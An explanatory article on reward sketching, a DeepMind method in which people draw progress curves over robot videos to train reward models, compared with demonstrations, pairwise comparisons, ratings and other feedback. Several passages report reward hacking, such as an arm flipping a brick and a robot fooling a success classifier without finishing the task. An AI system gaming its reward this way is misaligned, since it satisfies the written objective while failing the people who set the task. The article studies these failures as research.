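# Reward sketching: learning reward functions for robot manipulation from human judgements of progress

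## What reward sketching is and the problem it addresses

Reward sketching is a method for teaching a robot a new task from human judgements of how well its recorded attempts went. In one example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper must stack a green block on a red one in a basket 35 centimetres square, which also holds a blue block. Three cameras around the cage and three at the wrist film the scene, and sensors in the arm track its position. The recordings don't include a measure of how close the arm is to finishing the stack, but a person watching the video can tell whether the gripper is approaching the green block or has just dropped it. That person draws a curve over the video to show the arm's progress, low where it moves aimlessly and high where the blocks are stacked. A neural network learns from these curves to score video that nobody has annotated, and those scores are used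 to train the robot's controller. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the method on this setup in *A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics* (2019).

### Policies, rewards and stored experience

The controller is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. In the stacking setup, the policy acts ten times a second, and each action sets target speeds for the gripper's movement, its rotation and its fingers. An episode is one recorded attempt, stored as a sequence of frames and actions. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), which covers stacking on a very similar robot, each attempt gets 20 seconds, or 400 steps at that robot's faster rate.

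There are two broad ways to train a policy. Imitation learning fits it to the actions that a demonstrator took. Reinforcement learning, as *Physical AI* (2026) puts the contrast, optimises outcomes through rewards. It needs a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and it adjusts the policy to collect as much of that number as it can. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

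$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the algorithm maximises a sum, a good policy may pass up some reward now for more of it later. It also means that a mistake in the reward function does its damage at every step where it applies.

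In online reinforcement learning, the usual form, the robot acts, the algorithm updates the policy, and the robot acts again. This is slow on real hardware. Cabi and colleagues point to a program for the video game Dota that went through 180 years of simulated play every day, whereas a real arm cannot run faster than real time. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning trains the policy only on stored experience, without running the robot. The drawback is what *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes as distribution shift, in which the new policy may encounter combinations of situation and action that the stored data barely cover.

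Offline training also requires a reward for the current task at every stored step, including steps the robot recorded months earlier while doing something else.

### Why hand-written rewards are hard

Even a simple reward rule for stacking requires knowing where the objects are. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* gives a reward of 1 if the centre of the top object is more than 2.5 centimetres above the centre of the bottom one and less than 3 centimetres to the side of it, with the gripper open, and 0 otherwise. To locate the objects, the researchers calibrated three cameras, picked out each object by its colour, traced its outline and triangulated its centre, and they had to keep correcting the cameras' colour balance. The policy never received these coordinates, which were used to compute the reward, reset the scene between attempts and run a scripted controller for comparison. The paper also calls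 stacking "surprisingly difficult to define" across many shapes, and a tracker that finds the centres of three coloured objects is of little use for a piece of cloth.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list earlier projects that needed different equipment for other tasks, such as thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to detect whether a door had opened. Learning from camera images is attractive because nobody has to build a separate perception system for each task, but they argue that much of this advantage is lost if the reward function needs one. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds task-specific rules for computing a reward from pixels to the list, and calls many of these workarounds "manual and tedious".

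In simulation, though, the positions are available directly. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had a simulated arm stack one Lego brick on another. At first they gave a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. From an ordinary start, with both bricks on the table, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They then rewarded intermediate steps: 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it three centimetres off the table, and further amounts that rose smoothly as the distances shrank. With all these terms, the arm learned the task.

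Several earlier versions of the reward failed. In one, the arm did not stack the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, it flipped the brick over, because the programmers had measured the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) made the flipped brick a standard example of behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose. They also remark that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it.

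Reward sketching relies on that difference, and applies it to progress during the task as well as to the outcome. A person can see that an arm holding the green block above the red one is close to succeeding, even if they can't write a formula for the reward. The problem with Popov and colleagues' first reward was that it gave only a yes or no at the end, and judgements of progress give more information than that. Experiments have to test whether people judge progress reliably enough, and a learned reward can go wrong in ways that a hand-written one doesn't.

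### What a sketch is, and the 2019 workflow

A reward sketch is a curve between 0 and 1 that a person draws over an episode to show how much progress towards the goal they see at each frame. The annotator moves a cursor along the episode while the screen shows the matching frame, and the height of the cursor sets the value. Because the annotator sweeps through the video instead of stopping at every image, one person can label hundreds of frames a minute. The annotator marks frames where the task is done by drawing in a green band at the top of the drawing area, so the same curve records both progress and success. Visitors to DeepMind's project page, *data driven robotics*, can try this on a video of the stacking task.

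If the arm drops the block, the annotator can lower the curve. Annotators can also sketch curves for poor attempts at the task, or for episodes where the arm is doing something else. These unrelated episodes get a low curve and give the network examples of behaviour that does not count as progress on the task.

For a new task, the workflow of Cabi and colleagues runs as follows.

1. An operator steers the arm through the task several times with a six-axis mouse or virtual-reality controllers. These demonstrations spare the learning algorithm from having to stumble on a first success by chance.
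2. The recordings join NeverEnding Storage, a database that keeps everything the robot does, whatever the purpose or quality. It holds demonstrations, runs of earlier policies (including bad ones) and the output of a script that moves the gripper to random places. The portion with cloth alone came to about 36,500 episodes, or 191 hours.
3. People sketch a small part of this store. For stacking green on red they sketched 1,201 episodes in all, spread over several rounds.
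4. A neural network learns a reward model from the sketches. A reward model is a reward function that comes from data instead of from a programmer. This one learns mainly which frames within an episode rank above which others, and which of them count as success.
5. The reward model scores the stored experience, including what the robot recorded for other tasks. This step is relabelling.
6. Offline reinforcement learning trains policies on the relabelled store, with the robot switched off if need be.
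7. The researchers run the more promising policies on the real arm, and those episodes go into the store as well.
8. They look at what went wrong, sketch some of the new episodes, add demonstrations near the failures where that helps, and train again. Two or three rounds were typical.

Relabelling makes the method practical because the number of sketches needed depends on the task, not on how much experience is stored. The same few hundred or thousand sketches can therefore be used to assign rewards to any amount of past experience. A recording of the arm lifting a green block, made before anyone had thought of stacking, becomes training data for stacking. The final stacking policy, which learned only from stored data, succeeded in 60% of trials under ordinary conditions.

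Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that sketching still takes human time, that it does not suit every task, and that some tasks may need other strategies. It would probably work poorly where people cannsee progress in the video or where reasonable people would disagree about what counts as progress.

### Origin

The preprint dates from September 2019. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2020) is the peer-reviewed version, which appeared under this new title at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2020. Its abstract presents sketching as a way of eliciting human preferences, which places the method in an older line of research.

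The best-known work in that line is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward function from these comparisons while the policy trained on the network's current estimate. This worked in Atari games and simulated robot tasks with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and it took people between half an hour and five hours per experiment. Reward sketching keeps much of this arrangement. People judge behaviour they can recognise without having to define it, a network generalises their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on the learned reward.

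Sketching collects more information at once than a comparison, which yields only one ordering. A curve drawn over a 150-frame episode orders up to 11,175 pairs of frames, although these orderings are far from independent because they all come from one stroke by one person. The large store of recordings also matters because the DeepMind group could apply a new reward to recordings of any age, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained on new behaviour as the agent produced it.

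Reward sketching can also be used without a robot arm. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied it to agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds, with sketches on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first round, one contractor drew 500 sketches in eight hours, roughly one a minute, each over a segment of 50 frames.

### Another meaning of "sketch"

Robotics papers also use "sketch" to mean a spatial drawing used to instruct a robot. In *RT-Trajectory* (2023), a person draws a path for the robot's hand, and the policy follows it. *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025) converts a path drawn on two camera views into a three-dimensional trajectory, which the robot carries out to produce demonstrations for later training. Users of *AnyUser* (2026) draw on a photograph of a room. For example, a single sweeping arrow across a cluttered table directs two arms to cover that surface. *RT-Sketch*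 (2024) uses a drawing of the finished scene as the goal.

The horizontal axis of a reward sketch is time. The person who draws it is grading an episode that has already happened, and the robot never receives the sketch as an instruction. The sketch affects the robot's behaviour only through the reward model and the training that follows.

### Where the idea stands in late 2026

Progress models, reward models that estimate how far a task has advanced, now replace much of the sketching that each new task required, because developers train them across many tasks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) count reward sketching among the forms of supervision for such models in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 reward models, including progress models, that use large pretrained networks to judge robot behaviour in *Robotic Reward Models in the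 Foundation-Model Era*. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a progress model on 200 mostly short tasks and used it to score 50 others without new labels. Their annotators marked where subtasks ended and where attempts lost progress instead of drawing curves.

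## Choosing which judgement to ask people for

People can show what counts as doing well in several ways besides drawing a curve. They can steer the robot through the task, say whether the robot succeeded from a picture of the result, pick the better of two clips, score an attempt out of ten, or click on the moments where it went right or wrong. These methods take different amounts of time and skill, and the reward model has to infer whatever the person's answer leaves out.

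### Demonstrations and success labels

A demonstration carries the most detail, because it records every action as well as the result, but somebody has to produce it. About 15% of the human demonstrations that Cabi and colleagues stored ended with the task unfinished. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use a keyboard to steer a real seven-jointed arm towards a goal and past a block, and many of them struggled with the controls. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from five demonstrations per person, a reward function that would explain that person's behaviour. In several cases the function put so much weight on avoiding the block that the arm never reached for the goal when tested with the block closer to the arm. What people do can also differ from what they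 want. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves.

People can label success without any skill at controlling the robot. Singh and colleagues use such labels in a method called active goal queries. The user first supplies 80 images of the finished task. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that an image shows success, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward. At fixed intervals during training, the system takes the frame that the classifier has rated highest since the last query and asks the user whether it shows success.

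The highest-rated frame is picked because the policy learns to reach whatever the classifier rates highly, so the mistakes that matter are false positives. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It moved its arm in a peculiar way until the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0, although the task was not done.

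The robot succeeded in all ten trials of each task after 1.5 to 4 hours of practice, with 25 queries for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for putting a book on a shelf. The full method also treats the policy's own frames as examples of failure. When the robot learned this way but without the queries, it succeeded in 0% of trials with the mug, 100% with the cloth and 60% with the book, so the queries raised the success rate for the mug and the book.

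A yes-or-no label can describe a goal with several right answers, such as any empty slot on the shelf, but it doesn't record how close a failure came. The classifier's probability does tend to rise near the goal, and Singh and colleagues smoothed it further by training on blends of images. However, that rise comes from how much a frame looks like success rather than from a person's judgement of the robot's progress.

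### Comparing two clips

To turn choices between two clips (pairwise comparisons) into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that explains choices between pairs by giving each item a score. Here the score $R$ of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards over its frames, and the probability that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

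$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Suppose the network gives clip $A$ a total of 2 and clip $B$ a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person picked $A$ and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if they picked $B$, and the less expected answer changes the network more. The Elo system in chess likewise calculates the odds of a win from the gap between two players' ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

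The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so comparisons determine which clip is better but not whether either is good.

The contractors in the 2017 experiments read a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per answer. For simulated robots, training on 700 answers per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 answers and gave more mixed results. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. It is unclear how to write a reward function for doing backflips one after another, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do this from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give.

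They would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same result if they had used single frames instead of clips. On the simulated robots, a network that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from total scores, even though a program supplied both without error. They think this was because the scores varied widely in size. On Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

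When all the answers were collected at the start of training instead of throughout, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over.

### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

Each choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. An answer takes three to five seconds, so a person can provide at most 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the practical figure at a few hundred in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. People also have little basis for choosing if an agent explores at random and never does anything interesting, because the clips all look alike.

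To remedy this, they first trained the agent to imitate expert play and then improved it with comparisons. They tested this on nine Atari games, using a full schedule of 6,800 comparisons in some runs and a half, a quarter or a sixth as many in others. The combination beat pure imitation in seven games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert was not very good.

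Most of these comparisons came from a program that knew the game's score. Training on human answers worked about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating those movements. Reward sketching could have the same problem, because people who judge progress are also judging which directions look promising.

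Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons differently in DemPref, a method for robots where each answer takes a lot of effort to collect. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the gripper's distance from the goal and its height above the table. A demonstration gives a rough probability distribution over the weights, and comparisons then narrow it down. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons with no demonstration. Three demonstrations were worse than one on the simulated arm, probably because they were poor and led the algorithm to assign too much probability to the wrong weights. In the study with 15 people, users preferred the combination to demonstrations alone, but they complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the system to generate each comparison.

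Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical result for weighted-sum rewards: if people supplied every possible comparison, this would leave strictly less ambiguity about the weights than if they supplied every possible demonstration. This is because a person can compare any two paths, while a demonstration only shows that one path beats the others from the same starting point. The result is compatible with Palan and colleagues' description, since with only ten minutes of somebody's time, one decent demonstration may still narrow down the weights faster than comparisons.

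### Numerical ratings

A comparison between two clips cannot show that both are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) make this argument for ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. With ratings, a person watches one attempt at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good".

Their training method takes one attempt from each class, ranks the attempts by the network's predicted total reward, and penalises the squared gap between rank and rating. If a person rated three attempts 1, 2 and 0, and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. The loss uses only the order of the classes, so the absolute meaning of "bad" doesn't directly affect the reward model. Ratings add a common scale, so every attempt in the "good" class should outrank every attempt in the "bad" class, even if nobody ever saw the two side by side.

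It is unclear whether people find ratings easier than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people reported less mental effort with ratings than with comparisons. Both could be true, since easy answers aren't necessarily consistent, and choosing among three classes requires less precision than giving a score. In Kharyal and colleagues' own user study, ratings varied substantially between participants. People's standards also shift as a robot improves, so behaviour they once rated "good" can later be rated "neutral". Kharyal and colleagues' method allows for this by merging the lower classes and adding new ones at the top during training.

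In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, across ten simulated environments. Judgements about groups of similar situations generally did best, although demonstrations did better for a simulated swimmer. However, a program computed all the feedback from the true reward, so the experiment measures how much an algorithm can learn from each kind of feedback, but not how well people can give it.

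### Marking progress and regress

Comparing whole episodes gets harder as they get longer and more varied. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind had this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), with an agent that follows conversational instructions in a simulated house. Each five-minute episode had its own rooms, conversation and tasks, so people could not sensibly say which of two episodes was better. Setting up the same scene twice would have helped, but that is tedious in simulation and often impractical with a real robot.

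So annotators compared moments within one episode. They watched the video and clicked wherever the agent clearly got closer to its current goal or clearly made a mistake. When the agent was told to put a tissue roll in the bath, for example, they marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as regress. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

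The researchers called their model "inter-temporal Bradley-Terry". It has the same form as before, but the two things it compares are the same episode up to time $t$ and up to a later time $t'$:

$$P(t' \succ t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t}))}},$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has observed up to time $t$ and $U$ is the learned utility. Say an annotator marks progress at 10 seconds and a mistake at 20. The moments at 5 and 15 seconds then form a pair in which the later one is better, and those at 15 and 25 seconds form a pair in which the earlier one is better. Training ignores the pair at 5 and 25 seconds, because the marks between them have opposite signs. A sketch would settle that pair, since its height at 25 seconds shows whether the mistake cancelled all of the earlier progress or only part of it.

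During training, the agent's reward at each step was the change in $U$. The agent started from a policy that imitated people and continued to imitate them while it learned from the reward. In live tests, the people giving the instructions judged 89% of its episodes successful, which was 93% of the human rate and significantly better than imitation alone. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, the success rate roughly doubled. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

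Abramson and colleagues note that every mark counts the same and that people tend to mark what they can see at that moment. If an agent has to undo something to reach a later goal, annotators may mark that step as a mistake, and the agent will learn to avoid it. An annotator who draws a curve could make the same error.

### How much a sketch contains

A full episode in the 2019 stacking setup had 200 frames, which form $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ pairs of frames. A sketch is worth far fewer comparisons than that, for two reasons.

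First, most of the orderings follow from others. If frame 80 ranks above frame 50 and frame 50 above frame 20, nobody needs to ask about 80 and 20. A complete ranking of 200 frames contains at most $\log_2(200!)$ bits, or about 1,245. Second, the robot records ten frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At one frame per second, 20 frames remain. They form 190 pairs, and their ranking contains at most 61 bits. A curve that rises, drops once when the block falls and rises again contains less.

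At three to five seconds per answer, 61 comparisons would take about three to five minutes. An annotator who sketches hundreds of frames a minute can finish the episode in a minute or less. By this rough count, sketching is several times as productive as comparing clips, far short of a factor of 19,900. Comparisons can also draw on clips from many episodes, whereas a sketch covers only one.

Heights are less reliable for comparing moments from different episodes. Cabi and colleagues found that annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but often differed in the scale of their curves. The difference between a height of 0.6 in one sketch and 0.5 in another may only reflect who drew them. The band at the top for finished tasks gives some common reference, and the training loss is designed to handle the remaining differences in scale.

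### What a sketch cannot express

Sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare progress at two moments, and Cabi and colleagues include typical object manipulation among them. Lifting, stacking and inserting a plug all have a visible end state. Cabi and colleagues say sketching would be hard for tasks with cycles, such as walking, and for tasks where variable speed matters.

In walking, the body returns to the same posture with every stride. If the sketched curve keeps rising, frames that look alike get different heights, and if it rises and falls with each step, it no longer shows progress. Speed is a problem because a single frame doesn't show it, and the 2019 reward network scored one moment at a time, without memory. Even a careful sketch of fast and slow pouring would teach it little about speed. Comparing clips avoids both difficulties. The backflips that Christiano and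 colleagues taught a robot were cyclic, and so was the movement of their simulated two-legged runner, which learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg.

A sketch also records only one value at each moment. If a robot quickly gets a slice of toast onto a plate but tears it on the way, the annotator can lower the curve for the damage or leave it high for the progress, and the reward model gets no information about which they were judging. A single choice between two clips has the same problem.

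### Judging several qualities separately

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name their own criteria for comparing attempts. In the paper's toast task, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People give noisy answers when asked which attempt is better overall, but clear answers when asked separately about hygiene and plating quality.

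Annotators watch two full attempts side by side and pick the better one on each criterion, or call them equal. The reward model is a vision-language model (a large pretrained network that takes images and text), and its input includes the criterion's name. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same, except that each score is for one criterion. The policy's instruction then includes a target score for every criterion, so a user can ask for faster or more careful behaviour without retraining the policy.

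People gave about 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of attempts at the toast task, using 41 labels, many of them synonyms. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an ordinary comparison, because people could give several answers after watching the videos once. The researchers ran each policy 20 times per task on a real arm. In the table, the column for one overall judgement shows results for a policy that learned from between 800 and 1,625 ordinary comparisons per task. The last column shows results for a policy that imitated demonstrations and successful attempts.

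| Task | Pairs judged on several criteria | Success, several criteria | Success, one overall judgement | Success, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |

The averages are 75%, 34% and 37%. The bowl task favours the method somewhat, because it tests whether the policy can switch between bowls on request, and a single overall score cannot represent such a request. Without the bowl task, the averages for several criteria and for imitation are 73% and 40%, still a large gap. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, several criteria did only slightly better than an equal number of overall judgements, 84% against 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

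The benefit of letting annotators write their own criteria is less clear. They did so for the toast task, but the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three real tasks. The results therefore support asking about several qualities separately more than letting annotators choose the qualities. There is still a good reason to let them choose, since designers may not think of a quality such as hygiene until an annotator raises it.

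Torne and colleagues didn't compare their method with sketching. In their method, each answer covers a whole attempt, so the network has to infer which moments led to it. In their table-setting example, the scores rose at about the right moments, as the robot put down each plate, the cup and the cutlery. An annotator drawing a curve would have recorded those moments directly.

### A guide to choosing

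| Judgement | Suits | Main cost to the person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Tasks people can perform with the robot's controls, and rare successes | Skill at steering the robot | Wishes that differ from what the person did |
| Success label | Goals that are visible in one image | A quick yes or no, plus example images | How close a failure came |
| Pairwise comparison | Cycles, speed and style | Seconds per short clip, but many clips | Whether either option is good |
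| Rating | Sorting many whole attempts on one scale | One viewing per attempt | Which moments earned the rating |
| Progress and regress marks | Long, varied episodes | About 14 clicks in five minutes | How large each gain or loss was |
| Sketch | Manipulation with visible progress towards an end state | About a minute per short episode | Cycles, speed and separate qualities |
| Comparison on several criteria | Tasks where the manner matters as well as the result | Several answers per pair of videos | When within the attempt each quality changed |

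## Drawing sketches and fitting a reward to them

Sketching is quick because the annotator sets the pace of the video. In Cabi and colleagues' interface, moving the cursor sideways scrubs through the video and draws the curve at the same time. An annotator can move quickly through a stretch where nothing happens and slow down where the gripper closes on a block.

Sketching can take longer than watching the video. The robot records 600 frames per minute, so an annotator who annotates 300 per minute needs two minutes for each minute of video. In a 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues, people took 2.6 minutes to give numerical progress scores to each minute of robot video.

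During training, any sketched value above 0.85 counts as success. Each sketch is for one episode and one task. If the arm lifts the green block and holds it in the air, the sketch for the lifting task ends in the green success band, while a sketch of the same episode for the stacking task may end near the middle of the scale. NeverEnding Storage can hold any number of sketches for an episode, so two people can sketch the same episode.

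### Which episodes to sketch, and how many

In the first round, annotators sketched a random sample of demonstrations. Most demonstrations cover the whole range of reward values, from the first approach to the finished task. In later rounds, annotators mostly sketched episodes from newly trained policies, with an occasional demonstration or episode of random movement. A new policy reaches situations that the demonstrations don't include, and the reward model needs examples of those too.

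| Task | Sketched episodes | Episodes in the dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green block | 894 | about 37,900 | 2.4% |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | about 37,900 | 3.2% |
| Lift the cloth | 585 | about 36,500 | 1.6% |

The stacking sketches represent ten to twenty hours of drawing, assuming roughly 200 frames per episode and a sketching speed of 200 to 400 frames a minute. Sketching the whole block dataset would take about 320 to 630 hours, and people would have to do it again for each new task. The table gives the totals collected by the last round, so it doesn't show how few sketches would have been enough.

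Plugging a USB key into a port, a narrower task, needed far fewer sketches. Cabi and colleagues started with 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 more sketches while the robot practised. Within eight hours the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time, averaged over three repetitions. The gripper always started within a region six centimetres across, and the policy trained online on its own new attempts instead of on a large store of old ones.

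### Agreement on order, disagreement on scale

The training method relies on the finding that annotators agree on how moments within an episode rank by progress, but not on the scale. Cabi and colleagues do not quantify this agreement. Emotion-recognition researchers have measured agreement on similar curves, which people draw by tracing how positive or agitated a speaker seems during a video.

*The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) brings together much of this evidence. One study of filmed conversations used Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently several raters tell the same items apart, for which 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. For how positive the speaker seemed, alpha was 0.92 for the average height of the curve, but 0.49 for the size of its rises and 0.45 for the size of its falls. The raters agreed on which recordings were more positive overall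 but disagreed about how large each change was. They may also have used different scales, since alpha stays the same if one rater's numbers all run 0.2 higher.

That counts against using the heights, but it doesn't show that people agree on order. Direct comparisons are better evidence of that agreement. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.87 when people rated the intensity of an emotion with numbers, and between 0.94 and 0.98 when they said which of two cases was more intense and roughly by how much. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) cites similar gains from relative labels in market research and behavioural economics.

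One explanation is adaptation level theory, which the psychologist Helson developed in the mid-twentieth century. It holds that people judge each experience against a weighted average of earlier ones. An annotator who has just watched ten clumsy attempts at stacking might draw a higher curve for a mediocre attempt than they would after ten good ones. If so, even a single annotator's scale would drift over an afternoon.

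Colour allows a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the true intensity. Booth and Narayanan (2020), in *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing*, describe an experiment in which ten people traced the changing intensity of a shade of green. The average of their curves, after alignment in time, correlated with the true intensity at 0.90 in one task and 0.96 in the other. These correlations are high, so the heights are informative, but people followed the trends more reliably than they assigned the values.

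Booth and Narayanan (2024), in *People make mistakes*, describe how people overshoot when they mark a rise or a fall. People also adjust the curve when nothing in the video has changed, perhaps to correct an earlier value, and give the same stimulus different values at different times. Averaging several people's curves doesn't remove the overshoot, because many people make the same error.

A robot's progress is probably harder to score than a shade of green and easier than an emotion. The closest evidence from robotics comes from Cao and colleagues, who had 12 people annotate 100 robot recordings and two others review each annotation. Reviewers accepted 76% of the numerical progress scores, compared with 96% of annotations that only marked where subtasks ended. When annotators also marked stretches of good or bad action, reviewers accepted 90%, but these annotations recorded losses of progress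 that the subtask boundaries left out. Acceptance by a reviewer is a weaker standard than accuracy, and the annotators scored progress at separate points instead of drawing a curve.

A written rubric can also deal with differing scales by fixing the scale in advance. In *ACAP* (2026), each flower that a robot releases into a vase is worth 25%, so three flowers count as 75% for every annotator. In *HELP* (2026), annotators work from a plan of the task and mark only the frames where the task's state changes, using signed values to record gains and losses. Rubrics make values from different episodes comparable, but somebody has to divide the task into steps first, which is harder with a crumpled cloth than with four flowers.

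### Late curves and early ones

When people draw a curve while a video plays at normal speed, the curve lags behind the events. Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, measured how long six raters took to respond to five clear emotional events. The average delay was 3.18 seconds for ratings of how active the speaker seemed and 3.45 seconds for ratings of how positive. Most delays were between one and six seconds, and they varied with both the rater and the event, so no single shift could correct them all. Still, shifting every curve by the same amount, whether one, two or three seconds, made the emotion classifiers more accurate.

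At ten frames a second, a three-second delay covers 30 frames. If the arm dropped the block and the curve stayed high for that long, the reward model would learn to score a block lying in the basket as nearly stacked. Scrubbing avoids most of this delay because the picture stops when the cursor stops. Some delay can remain when an annotator sweeps quickly, so it helps to slow down around drops.

Scrubbing also lets annotators look ahead, which can make them change the curve too early. Someone who knows the block is about to slip may lower the curve while the grip still looks firm. The instructions should tell annotators to judge each frame by what has happened so far, because the reward network's input doesn't include later frames.

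### The reward network

The reward network takes the camera images and the arm's sensor readings at one moment and outputs one number. The images pass through a residual network, a standard design for image recognition, and then through a spatial softmax layer. In the related policy network, this layer reduces each of 64 feature maps to a pair of image coordinates, roughly where that feature is strongest. This suits manipulation because progress depends heavily on where things are. A final sigmoid function keeps the output between 0 and 1, the same range as the sketches.

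The network has no memory, so two moments with the same camera images and sensor readings get the same reward, whatever happened before. An annotator might keep the curve low because the robot knocked something over, out of view, ten seconds earlier, but the network can't distinguish that moment from an identical-looking one where nothing was knocked over.

### The two losses

Because the scales differ, Cabi and colleagues train the network to meet two requirements, one on order and one on success, rather than to reproduce the sketched values. Let $s(x)$ be the sketched value of frame $x$ and $r(x)$ the network's prediction. Each requirement has a hinge loss, which is zero when the prediction meets the requirement and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

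The ranking loss applies to two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ from the same episode:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + \mu_r\}\;\mathbb{1}_{s(x_q) - s(x_t) > \mu_s}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 when it doesn't. With $\mu_s = 0.2$ and $\mu_r = 0.1$, the network has to score $x_q$ at least 0.1 above $x_t$ if the annotator drew $x_q$ more than 0.2 above $x_t$. Pairs with a smaller sketched difference have no effect.

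The success loss applies to single frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = \max\{0,\; \tau_{r1} - r(x)\}\;\mathbb{1}_{s(x) > \tau_s} + \max\{0,\; r(x) - \tau_{r2}\}\;\mathbb{1}_{s(x) < \tau_s}.$$

Here $\tau_s = 0.85$, $\tau_{r1} = 0.9$ and $\tau_{r2} = 0.7$. A frame that the annotator drew above 0.85 has to score at least 0.9, and a frame below 0.85 has to score at most 0.7. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}, \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

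so a given error about success costs ten times as much as an equal error about order.

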